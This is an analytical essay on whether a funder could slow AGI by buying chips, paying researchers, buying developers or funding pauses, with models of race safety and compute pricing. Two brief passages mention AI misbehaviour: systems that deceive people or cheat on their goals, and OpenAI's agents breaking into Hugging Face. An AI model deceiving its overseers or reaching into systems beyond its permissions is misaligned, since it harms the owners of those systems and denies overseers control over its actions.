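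Much of the disagreement disappeared when Oliver explained what he was counting. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 to 500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2 to 5%, which Christiano was "probably happy to agree" with. Christiano guessed that such an increase could bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by one to two weeks. If the increase lasted only one year, he expected less than a week. Taking everything into account, he thought not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, while Oliver estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

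The formula supports Christiano on the effect of the investment itself. An increase of 2 to 5% at G = 5 moves the date by 4 to 11 days. Oliver reaches a larger estimate partly by assuming that the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly to AGI than most AI investment, and so count three to five times as much. That raises the formula's result to between two and seven weeks. The rest of Oliver's estimate comes from effects that the formula leaves out, mainly follow-on investment and a small chance that ChatGPT made the race between companies far more intense.

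Another commenter doubted that the major companies could use more than about $50 billion in 2023. On that base, $10 billion is a 20% increase and the formula gives six weeks, so the choice of base can matter as much as any view about rivalry. The investment boom that followed makes Oliver's small chance look more plausible than it did at the time, although nobody can observe a world in which OpenAI held ChatGPT back. Both men suspected that the effect on the date was not the most important one. Oliver worried more that ChatGPT had brought other companies into the race.

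### What slower growth would do

Interventions that change how fast compute grows can cause much longer delays than a one-time change in its level. Whitfill and colleagues studied this using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, though ideas may get harder to find. Both compute and the horizon grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. From this they derive that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

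To check the model, they compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the algorithms stay nearly the same while compute varies. As predicted, the horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its compute. They do not consider this decisive, since it covers only two families and the gains may level off at the top of the range.

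They then applied OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and estimated that AI systems able to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching 80% reliability would be delayed by seven years, because more of the progress it needs falls in the slow period.

The dates themselves are doubtful because they assume that time horizons double every seven months, while METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress no longer depends on more chips. Whether that can happen is a major dispute. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* argues that it is implausible because experiments need compute and real-world data. If it does happen, slower chip growth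 will delay AI progress much less than Whitfill and colleagues estimate.

The delay from halting compute growth also depends on when the halt begins. In one run of the AI Futures Model, a simulation that does let AI speed up AI research, AI systems that can take over a developer's programming arrive in 2030. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, they arrive in 2039. If it stops at the start of 2029, they arrive in March 2031, only about a year late, because the industry already has most of the compute it needs by then. Cutting a developer's compute to a tenth and holding it there has a more lasting effect, making progress about six times slower in the median simulation, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. Changes of this size would take something like a collapse in investment or an agreement between governments.

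### What a day of delay is worth

A simple calculation in an anonymous forum post values a one-day delay to AGI at about $0.5 billion, assuming a 10% chance that AGI will kill everyone. On that assumption, the delay gives 10 billion people a 10% chance of an extra day, or a billion days of life in expectation. Each day is valued at roughly $0.50, based on GiveWell's estimate that $300 million of additional funding would save about 30,000 lives, or one life per $10,000.

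The result is proportional to the risk, so a 1% risk gives $50 million. It also rounds up the world's population, which is closer to 8 billion. The largest uncertainty is the price of $0.50, which is what it costs to save a day of life through the cheapest charities. Most people value a day of their own lives far more highly. US agencies use about $10 million per life when they write safety rules. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is about $685 a day, so at a 10% risk a day of delay is worth about $23 billion to Americans alone. By the formula, a day of delay costs $3.2 billion. Buying delay therefore looks like poor value at GiveWell's price of $0.50 but a bargain at the US agencies' figure, provided that nobody replaces the compute.

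Delaying a catastrophe by a hundred years gains the years that people live in the meantime. A commenter on the post left out those years when questioning whether delay gains anything if the population stays constant. The commenter was right that the catastrophe would then destroy as many remaining years of life in a hundred years as it would today.

More importantly, the estimate assumes that the risk stays at 10% however long AGI takes. If the average person has 50 years left, a one-year delay at that risk is worth a tenth of a year of life to each person, the same as lowering the risk by 0.2 percentage points. So if safety researchers could use the extra year to lower the risk by more than that, most of the value of the delay would come from their work, and for people who care mainly about future generations, nearly all of it would.

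Jones, an economist at Stanford, values lower risk by what people would pay for it. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. If the danger falls at some point in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5 to 10% of income each year to reduce the risk could be justified. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

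Willingness to pay is only part of the answer, because the spending also has to work. In Jones's model the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

**s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.**

Here δ is the risk, V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, the right-hand side is 1.8%. A fuller version assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's national output would remove half of that removable part. Under those assumptions, the best amount is 15.8% of output a year for a decade. Gilson (2026) reports that the best amount averaged slightly above 8% across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, and was zero in about a third of them, either because the risk was negligible or because spending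 did little to reduce it. Jones's own minimum is 1% of US output, more than $310 billion a year.

None of these results depends on concern for future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

Jones assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much to spend on making it safer, so his figures support paying for delay only if delay lowers the risk. If all $310 billion were spent on removing compute, and no one replaced it, the formula gives a delay of about four months. The same money could pay for a great deal of safety research. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to fund such research, and that tax would also cause some delay.

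### What delay costs

If advanced AI would cure diseases and make people richer, each day of delay means that some people die who would otherwise have lived. About 170,000 people die each day. Suppose safe AI would prevent half of those deaths. With 8 billion people and a 10% risk of extinction, a day's delay gains about 2.2 million years of life, but about 76,000 people die whom AI would have saved. The years gained equal the years lost if those people would each have lived another 29 years. At a 1% risk, the break-even point is less than three years, so delay loses more years of life than it gains unless it makes AI safer.

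Jones's earlier work on whether to deploy AI at all similarly concluded that a fairly large one-time risk can be worth accepting if AI reduces mortality. *The AI Dilemma*, which summarizes and extends that work for non-economists, adds the possibility that the economy keeps growing without advanced AI. This weakens the case for accepting high risks, because society gives up less by waiting.

Waiting can also be dangerous. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that the years before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could carry an unusually high risk of engineered pandemics and wars between great powers. A later arrival also gives China more time to catch up, which the authors consider bad because they expect power to become more concentrated under an authoritarian government. But institutions would also have longer to prepare.

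Two of the authors put numbers on these considerations, leaving aside the risk that AI itself seizes control. Both rated the future 30 to 50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, but less valuable if that happens in 2045 rather than 2035. They admit that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. The comparison is also little help in judging deliberate delay. Forethought expects AI to advance more gently in the later scenarios partly because AI is harder to build in them, a difficulty that a funder would not create by holding back chips.

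### End time and early time

All these estimates treat every day of delay as equal. Larsen and colleagues thought that time just before AI becomes dangerous was worth much more than earlier time. Christiano's post on RLHF gives a reason. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to posing a real risk, and can watch them deceive people or cheat on their goals. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He did not think this did major harm, partly because so little work on reducing AI risk was being done each week in 2018.

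Early and late delay both benefit from growth in the safety field. If the field grows by 25% a year, the top of the range that Forethought gives for the effective altruism community, it does three times as much work per week after five years. A week's delay today moves the dangerous period a week later, when the field is larger. The advantage of a week gained near the end therefore depends on whether safety research needs more calendar time or more time with advanced systems. An early week is enough if researchers mainly have to work through theory or train newcomers, but if they need to experiment on nearly dangerous systems, slowing the industry today only gives them another week with systems that are too weak.

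Slowing down early can even leave less time at the end. If careful developers slow down now, they lose the lead that would have let them pause later without being overtaken. Christiano also worries about an overhang, in which companies that hold back spending for several years can then scale up much faster, leaving less time between the first worrying systems and the dangerous ones. He would rather the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a company that has already spent so much has less room to scale up suddenly.

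In the AI Futures Model, AI takes 16 months to go from automated programming to superintelligence without intervention. Stopping the growth of compute in 2029 delays automated programming by only about a year but lengthens the next stage to about four years. Almost three-quarters of the added time therefore falls after programming is automated, when the systems under study are far more capable. Forethought adds that a slower final stage would let funders spend much larger sums usefully, by paying for AI systems to do safety research.

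However, money saved for end time has less effect as the industry's spending grows. If that spending doubles every year, $10 billion that moves the date by three days now will move it by only nine hours in three years. For waiting to be worthwhile, a day of end time must be worth at least eight times as much as a day today, before counting any return on the saved money.

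## Could a funder slow AI by buying chips, people or companies?

The most direct way for a funder to slow AI is to buy what developers need and keep it from them. The funder could buy chips, pay researchers to stop or take over whole companies. The length of the delay depends on who replaces what the funder bought and on what the sellers do with the money, since many of them build AI.

### Chips

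At Nvidia's latest rate of sales, a tenth of a year's data-centre output costs about $43 billion. If buying it permanently removed a tenth of the world's compute, and compute grew fivefold a year, the delay formula gives a delay of 24 days, at about $1.8 billion a day. Each day of delay would cost a fifth more than it would have three months earlier, when Nvidia was selling $89 billion a quarter and the same tenth would have cost $36 billion, or $1.5 billion a day.

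At that growth rate, 24 days is an upper bound, because developers would keep the chips they already have. If compute grows fivefold in a year, four-fifths of the chips in use at the end of the year are new, so a tenth of the year's output is only 8% of the total. Growth for the industry as a whole is probably closer to 2.2-fold. The simple formula then gives 49 days, but existing chips make up a larger share of the total and reduce the effect more. Nvidia also has competitors, including Google, which designs its own chips, so the table assumes that Nvidia supplies 60% of new compute.

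| What the $43 billion purchase achieves | Delay at fivefold growth | Delay at 2.2-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| It removes a tenth of all compute | 24 days | 49 days |
| It removes a tenth of one year's new chips | 19 days | 26 days |
| As above, but Nvidia makes only 60% of new chips | 11 days | 15 days |
| As above, and others replace half of the loss | 6 days | 8 days |

In the last row, a day of delay costs roughly $6 to 8 billion. Half is only a guess at how much would be replaced, but rival chipmakers can sell more, and developers can keep old chips running longer or outbid less wealthy users. According to Tom's Hardware, the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter, while smaller cloud providers, industrial firms and other businesses bought $47.5 billion. A sudden shortage would probably hit the buyers with the least money and the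 weakest contracts, and few of those train frontier models.

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8%, so about $32 billion of the funder's $43 billion would be gross profit. Nvidia would have earned most of that anyway if it would have sold the same chips to someone else. But the purchase could also add a lot to Nvidia's profit by raising prices. If removing a tenth of the supply raised prices by a tenth, Nvidia would collect about $43 billion more a year across all its customers.

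Nvidia doesn't seem to need the cash to expand. During the quarter, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, and its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, mostly because of multiyear contracts for memory. A large new order would raise the future demand that Nvidia and its suppliers expect, which would lead them to build more factories. New factories take years to build, so the purchase would slow AI now and speed it up later. A funder who thinks the last months before dangerous systems are the most valuable would want the opposite.

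A short forum discussion, *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, considers persuading the few companies that make AI chips to cut production by 95% for several years. One objection in the replies is that any company that broke the agreement would gain enormously. Another reply describes a scenario in which cryptocurrency miners take up most of the world's computing power, which could either leave AI research short of chips or strengthen the incentive to build faster ones. A funder who buys chips and leaves them idle creates the same kind of demand as the miners.

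The idle chips also remain usable for several years. A later board could sell them, or a government could requisition them, which would give AI developers a large amount of compute at once. Destroying the chips avoids this, though Nvidia might refuse to supply a customer who planned to destroy them.

Money spent on a chip supplier's existing shares goes to other investors rather than to the supplier, but control is extremely expensive. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* puts Nvidia's stock value at $4 trillion, so half the company would cost $2 trillion before any premium. Even 1% of the shares, with 1% of the votes, would cost $40 billion, nearly as much as the chip purchase. Small shareholders sometimes win. In 2021 the investment fund Engine No. 1 gained three seats on ExxonMobil's board with about 0.02% of the shares, by convincing larger investors that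 its plans would make them money. It would be much harder to convince investors of that with a plan to sell fewer chips.

### Why buying coal might work better

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy. If a group of countries burns less coal, the world price falls and other countries burn more. If the group mines less, the price rises and other countries mine more. Bård Harstad's *Buy Coal!* (2012) proposes that the group buy foreign coal deposits and leave them in the ground.

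In his model, the group buys the deposits that would be barely profitable to mine. These are cheap because their owners give up almost no profit by selling. Once the group holds all the deposits whose mining costs are close to the market price, the remaining foreign deposits are either already in use or far too expensive to mine, so a somewhat higher price no longer brings more foreign coal to market. The group can then mine less without other countries mining more.

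This works only if the group can identify the marginal deposits and buy enough of them, sellers can't use the proceeds to create new ones, and governments respect the buyer's ownership for decades. Chips don't meet these conditions, because manufacturers can always make more and, with a gross margin of 75%, hardly any AI chips are only marginally profitable to sell. The nearest equivalent to Harstad's purchase would be to pay a supplier not to build a factory it was already unsure about. That could be cheap, but other companies could build one instead, and the supplier would have a reason to announce doubtful factories just to be paid for cancelling them.

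Even for fossil fuels, raising the money has been difficult. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of the Yasuní national park untouched if foreign donors paid it $3.6 billion. It had received about $13 million when it abandoned the plan in 2013. Each donor could hope that others would pay, a problem that a single very large funder would at least not have.

### People

Several forum writers have suggested paying the people who make AI more capable to do something else. One commenter wondered whether about $1 trillion could buy and shut down most projects aiming at AGI, at least in the West. The commenter also wondered whether researchers would accept money to sign binding contracts not to do similar work for a set time. *Convincing All Capability Researchers* discusses offering the top researchers large sums to work on alignment instead.

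A trillion dollars comes to $33 million for each of the 30,000 capability researchers that Linch guessed existed in 2022. If a funder invested the trillion and spent 5% a year, it could pay each of them almost $1.7 million annually for as long as the investments lasted. That is close to OpenAI's average stock compensation for 2025, which the *Wall Street Journal* put at about $1.5 million per employee. The most sought-after researchers cost far more. Sam Altman said that Meta offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million during its recruiting drive in mid-2025, and the *New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted a package of about $250 million over four years. A funder would have to beat such offers, and the developer could then raise them.

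Researchers are also easier to replace than their pay suggests. A company that loses a well-known scientist can promote her deputy, who probably knows most of what she knew about the current project. A company loses the most when a whole team leaves at once and takes knowledge that nobody has written down. So a funder would do better to hire one complete team than the same number of people from twenty companies. The effect would still fade as the developer trained newcomers.

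Contracts can do little to stop the researchers from returning to AI. California, where many frontier developers are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. A funder could employ the researchers and forbid them to do AI work, but they could resign whenever a developer offered more. Paying in arrears would help, because a researcher who returned to AI would lose the next payment, but by then she might have enough money to found her own AI company.

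Paying people to leave a field also rewards them for having entered it. A student choosing between chemistry and machine learning would find machine learning more attractive if success could lead to a $33 million payment for stopping. The funder could limit the offer to people already working at a frontier developer on a fixed date, but students may expect a second round. *Convincing All Capability Researchers* also warns that its plan could intensify the race to build AGI. That seems plausible, since outsiders would take an enormous offer as a sign that someone expects AGI soon.

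Paying researchers to switch to alignment, rather than to do nothing, would at least produce some work. One participant in the discussion expected that without a well-defined problem, a thousand newcomers would each find a reason to believe they had solved alignment. The funder would then need judges whose decisions the newcomers accepted, but even specialists disagree about what would count as a solution.

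A cheaper approach relies on researchers who already want to stop. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge, under which researchers would all stop work if enough of them signed. The proposal was inspired by scientists who agreed to halt their research towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules. A funder could support such a pledge by promising to replace the signatories' lost pay. The promise would cost nothing unless enough people signed, and it would attract fewer people who only wanted the money.

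### The Soviet weapons scientists

Governments have tried paying scientists to stay out of dangerous work. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons lost some or all of their pay. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 and paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. The US Department of Energy ran a separate programme with a similar purpose.

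The best evidence that the payments helped is Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. The survey measured only what people said they might do, and the grants did not go to scientists at random, so recipients may already have been less inclined to leave. Still, the result is what one would expect if the programmes worked.

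A 2007 audit of the Energy Department's programme by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, was much less encouraging. It found that more than half of the scientists paid in the projects it examined had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Although the programme was meant to reduce the danger from Soviet-era weapons scientists, officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes said its money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists.

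Conditions in Russia were far better for the funder than they are in AI. Russian salaries were so low that modest grants could compete with them, and the main employer was shrinking. A funder trying to buy out AI researchers today would be bidding against some of the world's richest companies as they expand. The precedent would fit much better after a crash in AI investment, when laid-off researchers might accept ordinary salaries to work on safety instead of joining less careful employers.

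### Musk's offer for OpenAI

Buying a whole developer would bring its models, chips, contracts and staff under the funder's control at once. But it would now cost more than the $1 trillion in the forum comment. Investors valued OpenAI at about $1.25 trillion in late 2026 and Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. Anthropic's founders also hold enough votes to refuse a sale.

On 10 February 2025, Elon Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer of $97.375 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled the company. Musk had helped found OpenAI and by then owned a competitor, xAI, which was one of the bidders. The letter set a deadline of 10 May (Mathews, 2025, *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk's lawyer sent to OpenAI*). OpenAI was considering turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. Under that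 plan, the nonprofit would have exchanged its economic rights for shares, and someone had to decide how many it should get.

Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw the bid if the board stopped the conversion. Otherwise, they argued, the charity should receive what an independent buyer would pay, according to Zawya. Even if the board refused the offer, it made a much lower valuation of the nonprofit's rights harder to defend. Control of a company typically adds 20 to 30% to its price, and occasionally as much as 70%. OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of up to $300 billion, so control alone might have been worth $60 to 210 billion.

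OpenAI called the bid a sham. In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) alleged that the bid letter contained no evidence of financing and that none of the investors had examined the business. It said that one of them, Ron Baron, had committed only $5 million and had suggested on television that the aim was to see inside OpenAI. OpenAI also said that in March 2023 Musk had supported a six-month pause in training more powerful models, days after quietly incorporating xAI. These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. But Musk did own a competitor, and he would have gained from OpenAI's difficulties whether or not he was sincere about its charitable mission.

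The board unanimously rejected the offer within days. OpenAI said reviewing it had required meetings, briefings from senior staff, and legal and financial analyses, which is a small burden for a company of its size. The restructuring went ahead in October 2025. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that the nonprofit kept control and held a stake then worth $130 billion. Musk's bid may have helped raise that figure, but OpenAI's valuation had also risen since February, and California's attorney general had spent months negotiating over the terms. There is no sign that the bid slowed OpenAI's research.

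Musk had also asked the court to block the conversion while his lawsuit continued. According to Fortune (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 because he had not shown he was likely to win, but she said she could bring the trial forward. The bid made his request look inconsistent, since it is hard to argue that a charity's assets must never pass to private owners while offering to buy them.

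In August 2025 the judge allowed OpenAI's counterclaims over the bid to proceed. The counterclaims accused Musk of unfair competition and of interfering with OpenAI's business relationships by publicising the letter (Swift, 2025, *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*). The ruling let OpenAI try to prove its allegations, but the judge did not find that the bid was a sham.

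Musk's own claims reached a jury in May 2026. He wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and reverse the restructuring. Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that the jury took about 90 minutes to decide that he had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Metz and Rocha point out in *OpenAI celebrates court win against Musk, but more challenges lie ahead* that the jury never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal. Trial evidence included messages in which he and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed buying OpenAI together.

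If the bid had succeeded, it would have changed who led AI development more than how fast it went. Musk would have controlled both OpenAI and xAI, and his fellow investors would presumably have wanted a return. A philanthropist who bought a developer to shut it down might be left with its models and debts while its staff continued their work elsewhere. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back within days.

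The former shareholders would also have over a trillion dollars to invest, and many of them know the AI industry well. A buyer could restrict some of them in a way that someone paying individual researchers could not, because California lets owners who sell their entire stake in a business promise not to compete with it within an agreed area. This could bind founders and some employees with shares, but not investors who put the proceeds into a rival abroad.

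### Paying developers to pause

Paying a company to pause would cost much less than buying it. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion for computing and other commitments over twelve months, so covering six weeks of those bills would cost about $8 billion. If five frontier developers had similar obligations, a joint six-week pause would cost around $40 billion, slightly less than the chip purchase.

Much of the apparent 42-day delay could disappear, because chip deliveries would continue during the pause and developers would resume training with more compute than before. Developers could also keep improving their methods with small experiments unless the agreement banned those too. An outside inspector would have difficulty telling some of these experiments from ordinary work on existing products. According to the delay formula, a developer that spent its $8 billion on extra chips would reach the next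 milestone three to five days sooner.

Paying only one developer to stop would mainly help its competitors. The funder could instead promise to pay only if every major developer agreed to stop. Even then, a company outside the agreement might catch up, or threaten to start a large training run to get paid too.

A funder could also spend billions on pauses that would have happened anyway. Anthropic announced its six-week delay without payment. Developers who expected compensation would have a reason to wait for an offer before slowing down. Harstad described a related problem in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (2016). The owner of a forest will preserve it if she expects someone to buy it for conservation, but the buyer sees no need to pay while she is preserving it. If the buyer never pays, she eventually starts cutting down the trees. A funder could reduce this problem by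 offering a fixed sum for a pause longer than the developers had already announced, with a short deadline and no promise of a second offer.

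## When does changing the price of compute or subsidising one developer make a race safer?

Buying a tenth of the world's AI chips would make the remaining chips more expensive, as would the tax on AI chips that Jones suggests. A discount from a cloud provider makes compute cheaper for one developer. These price changes affect how fast developers work, and they may also affect how carefully they work, because safety research needs compute too.

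*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. An outsider, such as a government, a chipmaker or a rich funder, can change the price that some or all of the developers pay for compute.

### The model in equations

A developer's performance is

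**p = B × Xₚ^β**

and its safety is

**s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ).**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Performance of the developer's system |
| Xₚ | Compute the developer spends on performance |
| B | How productively the developer turns compute into performance |
| β | Percentage by which performance rises when Xₚ rises by 1% |
| s | Odds that the developer does not cause a disaster |
| Xₛ | Compute the developer spends on safety |
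| A | How productively the developer turns compute into safety |
| α | Percentage by which safety rises when Xₛ rises by 1% and performance stays the same |
| θ | Percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1% and Xₛ stays the same |

The variable s is the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 4 means four to one, or an 80% chance. In the main version of the model, every developer can cause a disaster, so the chance of no disaster with two developers at s = 4 is 64%. In another version, only the winner can cause one.

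If θ is positive, more powerful systems are harder to make safe. θ could be negative in a market where only safe products sell. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they performed well but crashed.

A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of the total performance of all developers. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if nobody causes a disaster. If somebody does, every developer loses d. With compute at a price of r per unit, each developer tries to maximise

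**σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (Xₛ + Xₚ),**

where σ is the chance that there is no disaster. The authors looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer could improve on by changing only its own. They could not find a general formula for it, so a computer program repeatedly worked out each developer's best reply to the others until the choices stopped changing. Their results are therefore patterns that held across the many parameter values they tested, not theorems.

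### Dearer compute for everyone

Suppose the developers are identical and all use c times as much compute for both purposes. The extra safety compute multiplies safety by c^α. But performance also rises, by a factor of c^β, which divides safety by c^(θβ). Together,

**new safety = old safety × c^(α − θβ).**

More compute therefore makes the race safer if α is greater than θβ and more dangerous if it is smaller. Since developers buy less compute when it costs more, a higher price improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. (The paper's introduction states this condition the wrong way round, but its equations and numerical results agree on it.)

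If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. If two developers each start with four-to-one odds of avoiding disaster, the overall risk of disaster is 36%. With four times the compute and θ = 1.5, safety falls to about 0.71 times its old value and the risk rises to 45%. With θ = 0.5, safety rises to about 1.41 times its old value and the risk falls to 28%.

When the odds get worse, another unit of safety compute prevents more risk, so identical developers would shift a larger share of their compute to safety. This makes the change in the odds smaller but does not reverse it.

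Buying a tenth of the world's compute would have little effect on safety, whether good or bad. With the same α and β, it would change a developer's chance of avoiding a disaster from 80% to 80.4% if θ is 1.5, and to 79.6% if θ is 0.5. A funder should judge such a purchase mainly by how much delay it causes.

Nobody has measured θ for frontier systems. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improve at similar rates as they get larger. This hints that α and β are close, which would put the threshold near 1. OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face in 2026 only because they were capable enough. This suggests that θ is above zero, but one incident can't show whether it is above 1.

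### Cheaper compute for one developer

A small subsidy to one developer can make a race more dangerous, while a very large one can make it much safer. Jensen and colleagues held one developer's price fixed and lowered the other's. Safety fell at first unless θ was low, but the chance of avoiding a disaster approached 100% as the subsidised price approached zero.

The formula for winning helps to explain why. If a developer improves its performance by 1%, its chance of winning, q, rises by about q × (1 − q) percentage points, or 0.25 points when two developers are level. Suppose β is 0.5 and a subsidy lets one of them use four times as much compute for performance. Its performance doubles, and its chance of winning rises to two-thirds if the rival does not respond. Another 1% of performance would still raise either developer's chance by about 0.22 points, so both have almost as much reason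 to compete as before. The subsidised developer also has a more powerful system, which is harder to make safe.

With 100 times the compute, the subsidised developer would have a 91% chance of winning, and another 1% would raise either side's chance by only 0.08 percentage points. The rival would therefore have little reason to keep trying, and the leader could use its cheap compute for safety.

No philanthropist could afford a subsidy that large, since each frontier developer already spends tens of billions of dollars a year. The rival would probably give up well before the ratio reached 100, which reduces the cost, but grants to real laboratories are still likely to fall in the range where a subsidy makes the race more dangerous. An export control raises the price of compute for only one side, so it has a similar effect on the gap between competitors.

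### Which developer to back

Jensen and colleagues also studied a race in which one developer was twice as productive at improving performance, and halved the compute price for one or both. When θ was moderately high, subsidising only the stronger developer was safest, because a longer lead gave it room to spend on safety. When θ was higher still, giving no subsidy was safest, and subsidising only the stronger developer was second safest. When θ was low and every developer could cause a disaster, subsidising the weaker developer was safer than subsidising the stronger one, because a developer that falls far behind has a reason to spend less on safety.

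Most funders who worry about AI would rather back the more cautious developer than the stronger one. In the model, a cautious developer is one that believes safety is expensive (A is low). If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising this developer makes the race safer than giving its rival the same subsidy, provided the rival is far more complacent. When the two are more alike, subsidising the less cautious one can be safer. If every developer can cause a disaster, the cautious one may not be the better choice even when the difference in caution is very large.

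The results are similarly awkward when caution means expecting a disaster to do more harm. The paper attributes this to how each developer reacts to falling behind. If the funder helps the cautious developer, the reckless one cuts safety to keep up, and the cautious one may be unable to make up for it. If the funder helps the reckless developer, that developer has less need to hurry, and its cautious rival gives up less safety to catch up. In one test, where the cautious developer expected twice as much harm from a disaster as the reckless one did, helping the reckless one was safer at every value of θ tried. In another, where safety was easier to produce and performance harder, helping the cautious one was safer once θ was high enough.

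There is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind their opponent were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. A simple game can't show how a company with lawyers, customers and regulators would react, but the experiment does support the assumption behind the most surprising subsidy result.

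A developer that cared only about safety would be an exception, since it would not value winning for its own sake. Probably no frontier developer with outside investors fits that description.

### Racing to the Precipice

An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives a similar result without compute prices. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can improve its score by taking fewer precautions. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

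A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The teams also have a level of enmity, e, towards each other. At e = 0 they do not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the second team could overtake the leader only by cutting its own safety so far that winning would be worth no more to it than losing.

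Suppose there are two teams, e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.4, so its safety is 40%. If a funder raises the second team's capability by 0.3, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the leader's safety falls to 10%. If the funder raises it by 0.8 instead, the second team leads by 0.4 and safety is back at 40%. Only an increase of more than 0.8 makes the race safer than it was at the start. Any subsidy to the original leader would have improved safety.

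Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk depends on how many teams there are and what those teams know. The table shows the results of their formulas for µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
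| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams increase the risk in every column, though they can reduce it when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of many teams is rarely weak. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, so a funder might do more good by paying for joint projects than by strengthening one side.

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own. The paper described this as close to the state of AI research in 2013, but developers who compare their systems on public benchmarks every few weeks know far more. Jensen and colleagues assume full information throughout, so their model can't show what a funder would gain or lose by changing what developers know.

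### When developers can enter or leave

Jensen and colleagues also keep the number of developers fixed, so their model does not cover cases where a large subsidy brings a new company into the race or drives a rival out.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms increases both speed and risk. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also lower the risk of catastrophe, because each firm can put resources into safety as well as speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk. Firms then keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a disaster.

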